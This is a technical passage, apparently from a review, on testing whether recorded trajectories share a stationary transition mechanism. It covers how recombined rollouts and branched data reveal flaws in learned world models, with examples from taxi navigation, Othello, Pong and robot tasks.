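This test pools the trajectories and compares time steps, so it can miss lasting differences between trajectories. If half the boxes stay on one floor throughout and half on the other, the average push moves a box 3 centimetres both before and after any candidate change point.

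Hu and colleagues therefore look for groups and change points together, and they test the transition model directly. Their procedure starts with a guess about when each person's dynamics last changed, and then alternates between two tasks. The first is to sort people into groups. Each group has its own transition model, and the aim is to find the grouping under which these models give people's recent transitions the highest probability. The second is to find each group's most recent change point, using a likelihood ratio for each candidate step u:

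LR(u) = log-probability of the records under two models, one fitted before u and one after − log-probability of the records under a single model

Two models always fit at least as well as one, so a positive ratio alone is not evidence of a change. The largest ratio must exceed a threshold, which Hu and colleagues set by simulating random noise without a change. As in Li and colleagues' test, the window grows backwards until the test rejects. The sorting then begins again with the new change points, for up to ten rounds. Since the true number of groups is unknown, Hu and colleagues repeat the procedure with different numbers of groups and starting guesses. They keep the result with the best fit after subtracting a penalty of log N for each group.

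More trajectories make changes over time easier to find. The smallest detectable change shrinks roughly as 1/√(NT) for a group of N people observed for T time steps each, compared with 1/√T for one person, so a change about seven times smaller can be detected with 50 people. More trajectories help less with sorting people into groups, because the evidence about which group a person belongs to comes mainly from that person's own trajectory. If the trajectories are short, some people will generally remain in the wrong group however many others there are. Sorting is therefore less useful for a robot dataset made up of thousands of brief episodes.

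Hu and colleagues measured errors in change points and in grouping on simulated data that resembled the Intern Health Study, with three groups of 50 people over 26 steps. One group's dynamics changed once, another's changed twice, and the third's never changed. They measured change-point error as the distance between the estimated and true change points, divided by the time since the true change. They scored grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. When the actions had strong effects, in most runs the change-point error was zero and the index was 1. With weak effects, the error was close to 0.2 and the index was only slightly above 0.5. With medium effects, the results depended mostly on whether the method had chosen the correct number of groups.

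A simpler way to look for lasting differences between episodes is to test the Markov property. If the last push moved the box 4 centimetres, the next one will probably do so too, because the box is still on the smooth floor. The history therefore helps predict the next state, which it could not do if the mechanism were shared and the recorded state were complete. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) reviews tests of this kind. In one simulated game, a tiger stays behind one of two doors for the whole episode, and a player who listens for it hears it behind the wrong door 15% of the time. With at least 100 episodes, a test rejected the Markov property almost every time, even when the state included up to seven steps of history.

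Shi also applied two such tests to hourly records from six people with diabetes. Both tests rejected states that covered less than four hours, and the policy based on four hours had the best estimated results. The tests may have rejected the shorter states because the next blood-sugar reading depends on what happened several hours earlier, or because the history helps reveal which patient the readings come from. A longer history would help in both cases, but it would fully describe the state only in the first.

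*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends checking both assumptions before pooling the logs of language-model agents. One check compares models that use one and two previous states, and the other looks for drift in how runs end. If the logs fail either check, the paper advises dividing them into segments before pooling any counts.

### Later tests

Some change detectors don't test the transition mechanism. *Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) compares the long-run distribution of states in a recent window with that in an earlier one. The paper acknowledges that this method can miss a change of mechanism that leaves the distribution the same, as in the lamp example. It can also give a false alarm when only the behaviour policy has changed. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*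 (2026) describes earlier detectors that track rewards. These have a similar weakness, since rewards also rise when the agent's policy improves.

Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, avoid both mistakes by comparing the distribution of outputs for a given input. For a dynamics model, the input would be a state and an action, and the output the next state. Their method fits one model to each of two datasets and calculates how large each model's error could be at every input. The test reports a difference wherever the two predictions differ by more than these errors could explain. An engineer can therefore learn which states and actions a change has affected, and could keep pooling the records for the rest. The two datasets could be early and late steps, or two sets of episodes. The records within each dataset do not have to be independent.

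The guarantee depends on an assumption about how smoothly the outputs vary with the inputs. Without it, no useful test can control false alarms and still detect every possible difference, because the mechanisms might differ only at inputs that neither dataset contains. The theoretical error limits also depend on quantities that are unknown in practice, and they tend to make the test too cautious. Massiani and colleagues therefore estimate the limits by resampling the data, a method they describe as heuristic.

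### What the recordings cannot reveal

Passing a stationarity test is weak evidence of a shared mechanism if the test had little chance of detecting a change. Methods that compare the records before and after a change need enough data on both sides, so they can miss recent changes. For example, Li and colleagues used 22 weeks of data from the Intern Health Study but searched for changes only between weeks 5 and 18. Recordings made under one behaviour policy also can't be used to test whether the mechanism stays the same under another.

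The most serious gap is that no statistical test on the recordings can detect a change in the results of an action nobody recorded. Suppose the behaviour policy never takes action a in state s, like the driver who never brakes hard on ice. The results of that action could change halfway through the recordings, or differ in half of the episodes, without changing the probability of any dataset. A test depends only on the dataset, so it rejects equally often whether or not the change happened. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also rejects 5% of the time when the change is real.

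Rarely recorded actions cause a milder version of the problem. The averaged form of Li and colleagues' statistic weights each state and action by how often it occurs in the data, so a change in the effect of a rare action barely changes the statistic. The other form takes the largest difference over all states and actions, but when the data don't contain an action in a given state, it compares two extrapolations.

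Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change "dormant" if the data produced by the current policy have exactly the same distribution with and without it. For example, if a robot's current task leaves one joint idle, a weakened motor in that joint won't affect the data until a new task requires the joint. The robot therefore has to make test movements to detect the change. Nguyen and Huynh's method compares the response to each movement with the responses predicted for a healthy motor and a faulty one. It assumes that at most one motor is affected, and uses the comparison to work out which one and how much strength it has left.

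*DARLING* (2026) describes an agent that explores in a similar way while it learns. At regular intervals it chooses actions at random, and it keeps a separate record of the results for each state, action and time step, so it can notice a change in the effect of an action its current policy avoids. Both methods require access to the system itself. An engineer who has only the recordings can test whether the mechanism was shared for the actions the behaviour policy took, but has to assume it was for the rest.

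## Recombined rollouts and what their failures show

The tests so far use the recordings, but an engineer can also test the fitted model by giving it a combination that no episode contains and checking the prediction. Let h be the history of one trajectory up to some step, and let b₁, …, bₖ be a sequence of actions. A rollout of these actions from h is recombined if no recorded trajectory contains h followed by them. A rollout is also recombined if its history combines pieces of two trajectories or mixes real and predicted steps.

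By this definition, nearly all of the 9,000 rollouts used to compute a Push-T plan are recombined. Few of them could serve as tests, because most have no known correct answer to compare with the prediction.

### Where the correct answer comes from

The smallest change is to replace one action and keep the history. A tester might take episode 12 up to step 50 and push the block right, where the agent had pushed it left. The recording alone can't show what would happen next, but many simulators can save and restore a state, so the tester can return to step 50 and run the new push. If the physics is partly random, reusing the same random numbers shows what would have happened in that episode, while fresh ones give another draw from p(s′ | s, a). With a real robot, somebody has to put the block back by hand, and the new push then gives a real branch from almost the same state. Running several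 actions from one restored state gives common-reset branches, so the tester can compare the actions' effects directly.

A tester can also shuffle the actions in a batch of episodes, so that each history is paired with the actions from another episode. The true outcomes of these pairings are usually unknown too, so the test compares predictions with the recorded futures instead. If actions matter, predictions made with the wrong actions should match those futures less well than predictions made with the right ones. An action-shuffle score measures that difference. It shows whether the model uses the actions, but not whether it uses them correctly.

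A tester can also follow the history of episode 12 with the whole series of pushes from episode 340. The outcome recorded in episode 340 can't be used as the correct answer, because the block was somewhere else. The tester again needs a reset or a real branch, unless the outcome can be deduced. For example, if the pushes never reach the block, it has to stay where it is.

When two recorded episodes pass through the same state, a tester can use the recordings to check a recombined rollout. Suppose episode 12 at step 50 and episode 340 at step 90 have identical states. The tester can splice the past of episode 12 to the future of episode 340. If the episodes share a mechanism and the state is complete, the next transition in episode 340 is a fair sample of what the same action would have done in episode 12. If there is also no randomness, the whole recorded future carries over. Splicing works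 best in worlds with discrete states, such as street maps and board games, where two episodes can reach exactly the same state.

Finally, a tester can mix real and predicted transitions within one run, replaying the record at some steps and using the model at the others. A mixed run has no true outcome of its own, but the tester can compare its result with that of the fully real run and see which predicted steps move the two apart.

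### What a failure refutes

The test rests on three premises:

- M: the trajectories share one mechanism, which stays the same under the new actions.
- S: the state or history that the model receives contains everything that affects the next step.
- L: the model has learned the mechanism for the states and actions in the rollout.

If all three are true, the predictions stay correct under recombination, apart from chance. A wrong prediction therefore shows that at least one premise is false, but it does not show which. L can also fail for several reasons, so finding the cause takes a further check:

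| Possible cause | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms differ (M) | Compare the results of the same action in the same state across episodes and steps |
| The state is incomplete (S) | Add more history or a new measurement, and see whether the error disappears |
| The data are silent about the combination (L) | Look for similar records; if there are none, collect real branches and retrain the same network |
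| The network took a shortcut (L) | Confirm that the data cover the combination, then change only the feature that the shortcut would use |
| Errors accumulated (L) | Restart the prediction from the real state at every step, and see whether the errors become small |

The causes can overlap. For example, varying floor friction can count as a difference in mechanisms or as an incomplete state. But in an artificial world, the designer can guarantee M and S, so any failure must come from L.

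### Two routes to the same street corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built such a test from taxi journeys in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Every route follows the same map, and the current intersection and the destination together form a complete state. A training sequence gives the start, the destination and a series of moves such as north or south-east, and a network learns to predict the next move. The network is not quite a dynamics model, because it predicts moves rather than positions. But a move is legal only if a street leads that way, so the moves to which the network gives non-negligible probability indicate the position it has inferred for the taxi.

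The test splices routes at a shared state:

1. Choose a current intersection and a destination at random.
2. Generate two different routes of equal length that end at that intersection.
3. Sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route, using only moves with a probability above 1%.
4. Calculate the probability of the same moves after the second route. The network fails if any of them is not above 1%.

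The score, which Vafa and colleagues call compression precision, is the share of pairs that pass. The idea comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in formal language theory. In a minimal description of such a world, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. If two states are different, one must therefore allow a continuation that the other doesn't, but the shortest such continuation may be long.

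Checking one move at a time can mislead. If players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full, a program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The taxi networks had a similar weakness. In the detour test below, a random legal move replaced the network's choice at 10% or 75% of steps, always leaving a way to the destination:

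| Training routes | Legal next moves | Compression precision | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. To draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, Vafa and colleagues needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

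The random walks contained about 40 times as much data as the shortest paths, which could explain part of their advantage. Quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the traffic dataset was 14 times the size of the plain shortest-path dataset and produced a lower score. The same pattern appears in the board game Othello, where a network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. Skilled players and efficient drivers try few of the moves available to them, so their data don't show what the other moves lead to.

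### What later work found

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what such networks learn instead of the full state. They retrained an Othello network to output the board. The boards it produced were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal next moves. The original training had rewarded predicting legal moves, which requires only a rough idea of the board.

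The same paper describes a network that predicted planetary orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa, Chang and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. A comparison model given the true masses and positions recovered that law every time. This is evidence that the network learned a shortcut, but it comes from a new task and does not show how the original network would predict recombined orbits.

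Others have tried to improve the taxi scores by changing the training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks six times instead of once and added a second objective, in which a small dynamics model predicts the network's next internal state from its current one and the next move. Compression rose from 0.65 with ordinary training to 0.71, and the share of valid routes with 75% detours rose from 85% to 95%. The two measures do not always agree. Another training method scored only 0.32 for compression, yet 87% of its routes with detours were valid. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) obtained better compression on the shortest-path data by training a network to predict several moves ahead.

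Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) challenge the original conclusion most directly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they averaged the random-walk network's internal activity over many visits to each intersection. They then identified the taxi's position on new routes by finding the nearest average, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Next, they edited the activity to match a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the right move for the new position, which it never did without the edit. A simple readout also recovered where 89% of legal moves lead. On this evidence, the network had learned the map and used it to choose moves.

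The network failed half of the splicing tests. To find out why, Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed. In every pair, the network had placed both routes at the correct intersection when they met. The errors came later, during the continuations. For the same pairs of 12-move routes, the score was 0.98 with a nearby destination and 0.17 with a distant one.

Both the data and the network contribute to these failures. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a space of roughly 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for a wrong intersection can dominate, and the network may then choose a move that is legal only there. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1% of the training distribution. In a test with randomly chosen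 journeys, they made up 5.4% of the states and accounted for 57% of the routes that left the map.

Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the diagnosis, but about three pairs in ten still failed. The diagnosis doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest paths or simulated traffic. Only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively, could be identified reliably in those networks, so they seem to lack an accurate map altogether. Low scores on the same test can therefore have different causes in different networks.

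The two groups partly disagree about what it means to recover a map. Vafa and colleagues require the network to allow exactly the right routes, and it fails that standard regardless of what map it contains internally. This is the standard that matters for planning, since a correct map is little help if the network tracks its position on it incorrectly. The internal evidence is more useful to someone repairing the network, because it suggests collecting data on long journeys to distant destinations.

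### Swapping real and predicted steps

The taxi test compares whole continuations, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the steps responsible when a policy's real total reward differs from the model's prediction. For each step of the real run, the method either replays the recorded transition or uses the model's prediction. Once a predicted state differs from the recorded one, the model must also generate the later steps, because the record doesn't contain what would follow from the predicted state.

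Let Z be the set of steps assigned to the model. Apart from the sign, the method measures

v(Z) = total reward of the mixed run − total reward of the real run

When Z is empty, v is zero, and when Z contains every step, v is the whole gap. The effect of replacing one step depends on which others have already changed. The method therefore uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Each step's share is its average effect over all the orders in which the T steps could be replaced:

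φₜ = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [v(Z ∪ {t}) − v(Z)], summed over all sets Z that do not contain t

The steps' shares add up to the whole gap between the real and predicted rewards. Suppose a two-step run has a real reward of 4 and a predicted reward of 10. Replacing only the second transition with the model's prediction gives 6. Replacing the first gives 10, because the run then leaves the recorded trajectory and the model generates the second step too. The first step therefore adds 6 if it is replaced first and 4 if it is replaced second, so its share is the average, 5. The second step adds 2 if it is replaced first and nothing if it is replaced second, so its share is 1.

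A run of T steps has 2ᵀ possible mixtures, far too many to try. Li, Lee and colleagues begin by treating each half of the run as a single player. They discard any block with almost no share, halve the remaining blocks and repeat, which takes 11 rounds for a run of 1,860 steps. This assumes that few steps matter and that their effects point in the same direction. If two errors in one block had opposite effects, they could cancel, and the method would discard both.

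In the first experiment, the normal version of the video game Pong stood in for the model, and a version with 15 brief screen blackouts stood in for the real world. The blackouts reduced the policy's score from 21 to 15. The method traced the loss to two of them, at steps 536 and 1,311, although the first did not lead to a lost point until about step 600. It needed 156 mixed runs, while estimating all the Shapley values at once did not find both blackouts even with 5,000.

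Learned models gave less clear results. One was DIAMOND, which generates frames of Pong, and the other was LeWorldModel, on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. The correct attributions were unknown, so Li, Lee and colleagues counted how many real transitions they had to insert before the model predicted the real outcome. They inserted them in order of Shapley value or of ordinary prediction error:

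| Order of insertion | DIAMOND, out of 100 steps | LeWorldModel, out of 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values in the direction of the gap | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Largest Shapley values of either sign | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Error in the predicted frame | 6.0 | not available |
| Error in the predicted latent state | 7.3 | 6.4 |

The large advantage on Pong came from an ordering that did worse than plain prediction error on the cube task. Ordering by size was only slightly better on average in both tasks, and on the cube task it still required replacing about half of the run. The mixtures are also less realistic with DIAMOND. Its frames never match the real ones exactly, so the method inserts recorded frames even when the imagined game has diverged from the recording.

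Li, Lee and colleagues hand-picked a driving example that shows what Shapley values can add. A car was waiting at a red light, but in the world model's video the light soon turned green and the car drove nearly six metres. Inserting the real images for 0.8 seconds, starting about one second into the run, kept the car still. The Shapley values showed that the harm arose in this period, although ordinary prediction error ranked it among the least faulty. Finding the cause took a further test, the restart check in the table of causes. The light stayed red when the model started from real images and turned green only when it continued from its own, which in this case identifies accumulated error.

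### Why a pass is not proof

A model that passes has predicted correctly for the recombinations tested, but it may still fail on others. Vafa and colleagues found failures in the random-walk network only in the harder versions of their tests. The network scored 100% for compression when the continuations were one move long, but 50% with full continuations. It handled detours at 10% of steps, but not at 75%.

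If a model correctly predicts 300 recombinations drawn at random, its failure rate on such recombinations could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 90 of the 9,000 rollouts behind a Push-T plan would be wrong. The failure rate during planning could be much higher, because a planner searches for promising actions instead of sampling from the test distribution. A benchmark such as *AnyGoal* can cover a wider range of combinations, but no finite set includes everything a planner might try.

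Tests that rely on a logical constraint can also give high scores to consistent mistakes. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller taxi network during training. After 200 updates its compression score was 0.40, not far below its final 0.48, yet only 1.8% of its routes stayed on the map. The two histories in a pair often led to the same wrong continuations.

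## When the records do not determine what another action would do

A model can fail on a recombined rollout even if every episode had the same mechanism, the state was complete and training reached the lowest possible loss. This happens when several mechanisms fit the records equally well but predict different outcomes for actions that the behaviour policy never took. All of them have the same training loss, so minimising it does not favour the true one.

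Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives about the smallest possible example. There is one situation with two actions, and the behaviour policy always takes action 0:

| | Result of action 0 | Result of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0 | 0 |
| Second environment | 0 | 1 |

In both environments, every record shows action 0 and result 0. Each environment has a single fixed mechanism, so both would pass any test for stationarity or homogeneity. As with hard braking on ice, more records of the same kind would not show what another action would do.

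### The price of not knowing

Yu uses a similar pair of environments to prove a theorem about decisions. Action 0 now earns 1/2 in both. Action 1 earns 1 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. The learner knows all this but not which environment it is in. It also receives the exact distribution of the records, equivalent to unlimited data. Its regret is how much less its policy earns than the best policy would.

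Let p be the probability with which the learner chooses action 1. The records are identical in the two environments, so p must be too:

Regret in the good environment = (1 − p)/2

Regret in the bad environment = p/2

Whatever p is, at least one of these regrets is 1/4 or more. Tossing a coin is the safest choice, because it gives a regret of 1/4 in both environments. A learner that imitates the records always takes action 0, so its regret in the good environment is 1/2. But a single trial of action 1 reveals the environment, and the learner can then choose the best action with no regret.

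The theorem also matters for average regret. If the two environments are equally likely, the average regret is ½ × (1 − p)/2 + ½ × p/2, which is 1/4 for every p, so no way of choosing does better than any other. To improve on this, the learner needs a reason from outside the records to think one environment is more likely.

The theorem makes experiments look a little better than they are. Results in these environments involve no chance, so one trial is enough, and Yu doesn't count the loss from that trial. In the bad environment the loss is 1/2, which hardly matters if the same choice will come up a thousand times. For a driver who has never braked hard on ice, the loss from one trial could be very large.

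### A perfect fit with the wrong response to actions

With continuous actions, the gap in the records is harder to notice. Suppose that the state z and the action a are single numbers, and the true mechanism is

z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a

If the behaviour policy always chooses a = z, every record satisfies z′ = 0.9z, so a model that predicts 0.9z and ignores the action fits the records perfectly. If a planner then evaluates the opposite action, a = −z, the model still predicts 0.9z, but the true next state is 0.5z − 0.4z = 0.1z.

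The model z′ = cz + (0.9 − c)a fits the records equally well for any value of c. One such model is z′ = 1.3z − 0.4a, which gives the action's effect the wrong sign. If the state is 1 and the goal is 0, the action that reaches the goal is −1.25. A planner using this model would instead choose 3.25, which would move the state to 1.8, further from the goal than it started.

Which of these models a network learns depends on details of its training. Suppose a linear model starts with both weights at zero and learns by gradient descent. Its two inputs are always equal, so the weights receive equal updates and both end at 0.45. For a = −z this model predicts 0, close to the true 0.1z. If the true mechanism had been 1.3z − 0.4a, the records and the trained weights would have been the same, but the correct answer would have been 1.7z.

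If the states in these records ranged widely, the actions would range just as widely, so the marginal support could be complete. The records would still lack conditional action variation, meaning differences between the actions taken in the same state, because the state fixes the action exactly.

### How much variation is enough

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study this problem for models that have to learn their own latent state as well. They assume a simple world. The true state z is a list of numbers that changes according to

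zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + noise

where A and B are fixed matrices and the noise is Gaussian. The model sees z only through a distorting but reversible camera. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and at every step each coordinate of the state has mean zero and variance one and is independent of the others. The model trains much as LeWorldModel does, but its latent states must have exactly the same Gaussian distribution as the true states.

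Two margins determine whether such a model can recover the truth. One concerns the latent state:

γ = λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²

R is the covariance of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. Its eigenvalues λ are the shares of variance that can be predicted in different directions. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.5. A curved feature, such as the square of a coordinate, then has a predictable share of at most 0.6² = 0.36. An encoder that replaced a true coordinate with a curved feature would therefore have a higher training loss, and γ = 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. If the weaker share were only 0.3, a curved feature might be easier to predict than one of the true coordinates, and the encoder could lower its loss by keeping the curved feature instead.

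The other margin, ρ, measures conditional action variation, which is the variance left in the action once the state is known, in the direction of action space where that variance is smallest. A robot that varies its pushes freely from left to right but always uses the same force has a ρ of zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if both margins are positive, any model that reaches the lowest possible loss recovers the true state, apart from a rotation or reflection of the coordinates. Its predictor then gives the correct average next state for every state and action, including actions far from those the policy usually took. The result covers these actions because of the Gaussian assumption. Gaussian noise, however small, gives some probability to actions in every region, so with unlimited data a continuous predictor can't be wrong in any region without raising the loss. The theorem doesn't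 cover finite datasets, imperfect training, or the spread of the next state.

### How a small error becomes a large one

A positive ρ may still be too small to be useful. Zhang and colleagues compare a model's squared error on the recorded kind of behaviour with its error on a broader set of actions, which have the same average in each state but a variance of one in every direction. They show that for any d above zero, some continuous predictor has

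error on recorded behaviour = d, and error on the broader actions = d/ρ

If the policy's exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then ρ = 0.01 and the factor is 100. This factor applies to the squared error, so the typical error grows tenfold.

The scalar example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the policy plays a = z plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model that predicts 0.9z is now wrong by 0.4 times the noise, typically 0.04. For actions that differ from the usual one by about 1, it is wrong by about 0.4. The smaller error would be easy to overlook. If the states have a variance of one, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the true model has a loss of about 0.188 because of the randomness in the system, compared with 0.190 for the wrong model.

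More data can make up for weak exploration noise in the actions, but no amount of data is enough if there is no noise. When a linear model is fitted to n independent records, the error in its weight on the action is proportional to 1/(σ√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 therefore requires 100 times as many records for the same precision.

A model can attain the factor 1/ρ, but the factor is not a bound on all models. Zhang and colleagues construct their predictor so that its whole error lies in the direction that the policy explored least. A model that is wrong only about the effect of the state would make the same error on both sets of actions, giving a factor of 1. A flexible network could do worse than 1/ρ by fitting well near the recorded actions and departing from the true dynamics beyond them.

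Zhang and colleagues trained networks on simulated systems with two-dimensional states and actions, observed through four different distortions. Each network was trained on 100,000 transitions. The exploration noise ranged from 0 to 1 across datasets, and the part of the action that depended on the state shrank as the noise grew. This kept the overall spread of the actions the same and mainly changed how much they varied in a given state. Without noise, the networks predicted recorded behaviour accurately but made large errors when tested on a wider range of actions, and they couldn't separate the effect of the state from the effect of the action. Both problems shrank as the noise increased.

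Planning also improved with more noise in the training data. The planner chose among 210 six-step action sequences. Every goal was a point that one of these sequences would reach exactly, so a planner with a perfect model would always reach it. With little noise, the chosen sequence could end far from where the model had predicted, but with plenty of noise, the average distance from the goal was close to zero.

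Real datasets are neither linear nor Gaussian, but we can still estimate how much their actions vary given the history. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (Lee, Suh and Lee, 2026) does this for several benchmark tasks by fitting a model of the behaviour policy to the recordings and drawing actions from it for the same history. The variance of these actions, as a share of the total variance, was 0.19 in Push-T, 0.24 in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, 0.25 in one where a cup on a string must hold a ball, and 0.61 in one where a finger turns a spinner. So in the first three tasks, the history largely determines what the policy will do. These figures are averages over all directions of action space, so actions may vary much less in the least explored direction.

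### Several actions from one state

The most direct remedy is to try other actions and record what happens. Common-reset branches, in which several action sequences start from one restored state, can train a model as well as test it. In *FIRM-WM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add these branches to ordinary recordings. For the cube task, they chose 128 recorded states and ran 16 action sequences from each, giving 2,048 branches of 25 steps. They selected the states and sequences without regard to success or reward.

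Their model reached the goal in 99.0% of trials on a task of navigating between two rooms, 92.7% on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to match a target pose, and 88.0% on the cube task. LeWorldModel scored 89%, 88% and 70% on the same trials with the same planning procedure. But branches were not the only change. FIRM-WM also learns from labels that give the true positions of objects or joints, and it splits its state into a part that the planner compares with the goal and a part that carries information such as speed. Wu and colleagues retrained the whole system on different data to separate these effects:

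| | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 88.0% | 70.0% |
| FIRM-WM, ordinary recordings only | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| FIRM-WM, branches only | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| FIRM-WM, both | 92.7% | 88.0% |

On the cube task, adding branches contributed 8.3 points of the 18-point improvement, and the rest came without them. On Reacher, branches contributed 3.4 points, and the total improvement was small enough that two of the three training runs were not clearly better than LeWorldModel. Wu and colleagues did not run this comparison on the navigation task, so it is unknown how much of its 10-point gain came from the branches.

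Adding branches also adds data, which could explain part of their benefit. But on the cube task, 2,048 branches alone did slightly better than 4,096 ordinary segments alone, so variety seems to matter there as well as quantity. The low score for branches alone on Reacher illustrates the risk of training only on branches, since they start from a few hundred states and a model must also predict what happens from other states.

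FIRM-WM scored 75.7% on Push-T, against 90.0% for LeWorldModel, even though its training included 8,192 branches. Wu and colleagues suspect that their small deterministic model can't represent long periods of contact between the agent and the block. Resets were also less exact on this task because the simulator lets users set positions and some speeds, but not everything that affects contact. When Wu and colleagues replayed recorded actions after a reset, the worst replay missed the recorded outcome by almost the task's full margin of error. Most replays were much closer, so inexact resets are probably not the main reason for the lower score.

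### Branches as both training data and test

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *OPENWAM*. The first author, Heng Yu, is not the Yang Yu of the regret theorem. OpenWAM is a family of robot models that predict both video and actions. One of them, a forward model, takes the current camera image, the robot's position and a series of actions, and predicts the video that will follow. The training data come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as stacking bowls or turning on a stove. The demonstrations contain only what a competent operator did, so Yu and colleagues restored states from them and ran other actions.

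They then tested the model on 160 situations, with 16 action sequences from each. For every sequence, they checked whether the predicted video was closer to the real outcome of those actions than to the outcomes of the alternatives:

| Training data | Right outcome out of 2 | Right outcome out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 68.3% | 21.1% |
| Branches | 93.6% | 71.3% |
| 60% branches, 40% demonstrations | 91.8% | 67.7% |
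| Guessing | 50% | 6.25% |

The model design was the same in every row, so the difference comes from the data. The model trained on demonstrations had learned something about the effects of actions, but usually not enough to pick the right outcome out of 16. The test measures an ability that planning requires, which is comparing several actions from one state. However, the test's alternatives came from the same kind of branching as the training data, and its predictions were short, so a planner that searches for unusual actions or looks further ahead would be a harder test.

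Yu and colleagues also trained inverse models, which infer the actions needed to produce what a video shows, and paired them with a video predictor adapted to four new tasks. Without the written instruction or earlier history as input, an inverse model trained on demonstrations succeeded in 21.5% of attempts, and one trained on the mixture succeeded in 84.0%. When the models received both inputs, the mixture raised success only from 44.5% to 47.0%. One possible reason is that these inputs let the model predict what the operator would normally do, so it had less need to learn how actions change the scene.

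### Getting more from the actions already recorded

Another approach changes the training objective but not the data or the planner. Latent prediction doesn't guarantee that the latent state keeps everything an action affects, because an encoder can lower its loss by favouring features that are easy to predict. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second task, in which a network receives the history and the next latent state and has to pick the action actually taken from 33 candidates. The other 32 come from the fitted model of the behaviour policy, so they are all plausible in that situation. The network needs information about the action's effect to tell the candidates apart, so the encoder learns to preserve that information.

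Averaged over five tasks and two planning methods, success rose from 51.5% with the base model, LeWorldModel, to 60.8%. A version that estimated the action directly, by squared error, reached 53.9%. Lee and colleagues show that training with squared error can miss useful information. Suppose the next state shows how hard the agent pushed but not in which direction. The best estimate of the action is then zero for both a gentle and a hard push, so the encoder can't reduce the error by recording the strength. Recording the strength does help when the task is to pick the action from a list, because it rules out candidates of the wrong strength.

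The choice of alternatives made a large difference:

| Source of the 32 alternatives | Ball and cup | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's likely actions for that history | 39.3% | 73.6% |
| Actions from anywhere in the dataset | 31.6% | 67.2% |
| Uniformly random actions | 23.3% | 60.9% |
| No such task (base model) | 27.1% | 62.7% |

The network identified the true action most accurately when the alternatives were uniformly random, but planning was worse in that case than with no extra task. Random alternatives are often implausible given the history, so the network can reject them without using the next state.

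This method cannot reveal the effect of an action that nobody took. All 33 candidates are paired with the one recorded next state, so the training data do not include the next states that the other 32 would have produced. In the scalar example, where the policy always chooses a = z, every alternative drawn from the policy would equal the true action, and the network could do no better than chance. Random alternatives would not help either, because the network could identify the true action by checking which candidate equals z.

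The method can therefore help only where the records already contain some variation in the actions taken under the same conditions, and ordinary training would fail to use it. Even then, the reason for the gains is uncertain. In a small experiment where the encoder, predictor and extra task were trained together, Lee and colleagues found no advantage over ordinary training, which had already preserved the relevant information.

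### When nobody can reset the system

One objection to these remedies is that they work only in simulators. A factory can't undo the wear on a machine, and a clinic can't give the same patient two treatments from exactly the same starting point. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for reusing dynamics models on new tasks comes mainly from simulation, and that real robots will need methods that learn from less physical data. Researchers can run the branches in a simulator of the real system, but the results then reflect the simulator's mechanism, which may differ from the real one in the respects that matter.

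Exact resets are convenient but not necessary. Zhang and colleagues' result requires only that actions vary among similar states, which a policy can achieve by adding noise during ordinary operation. In the Intern Health Study, weekly randomisation gave doctors in similar states different treatment, and the records show the results of both. Because this comparison combines different people at different times, it relies more on a shared transition mechanism than a comparison using resets would.

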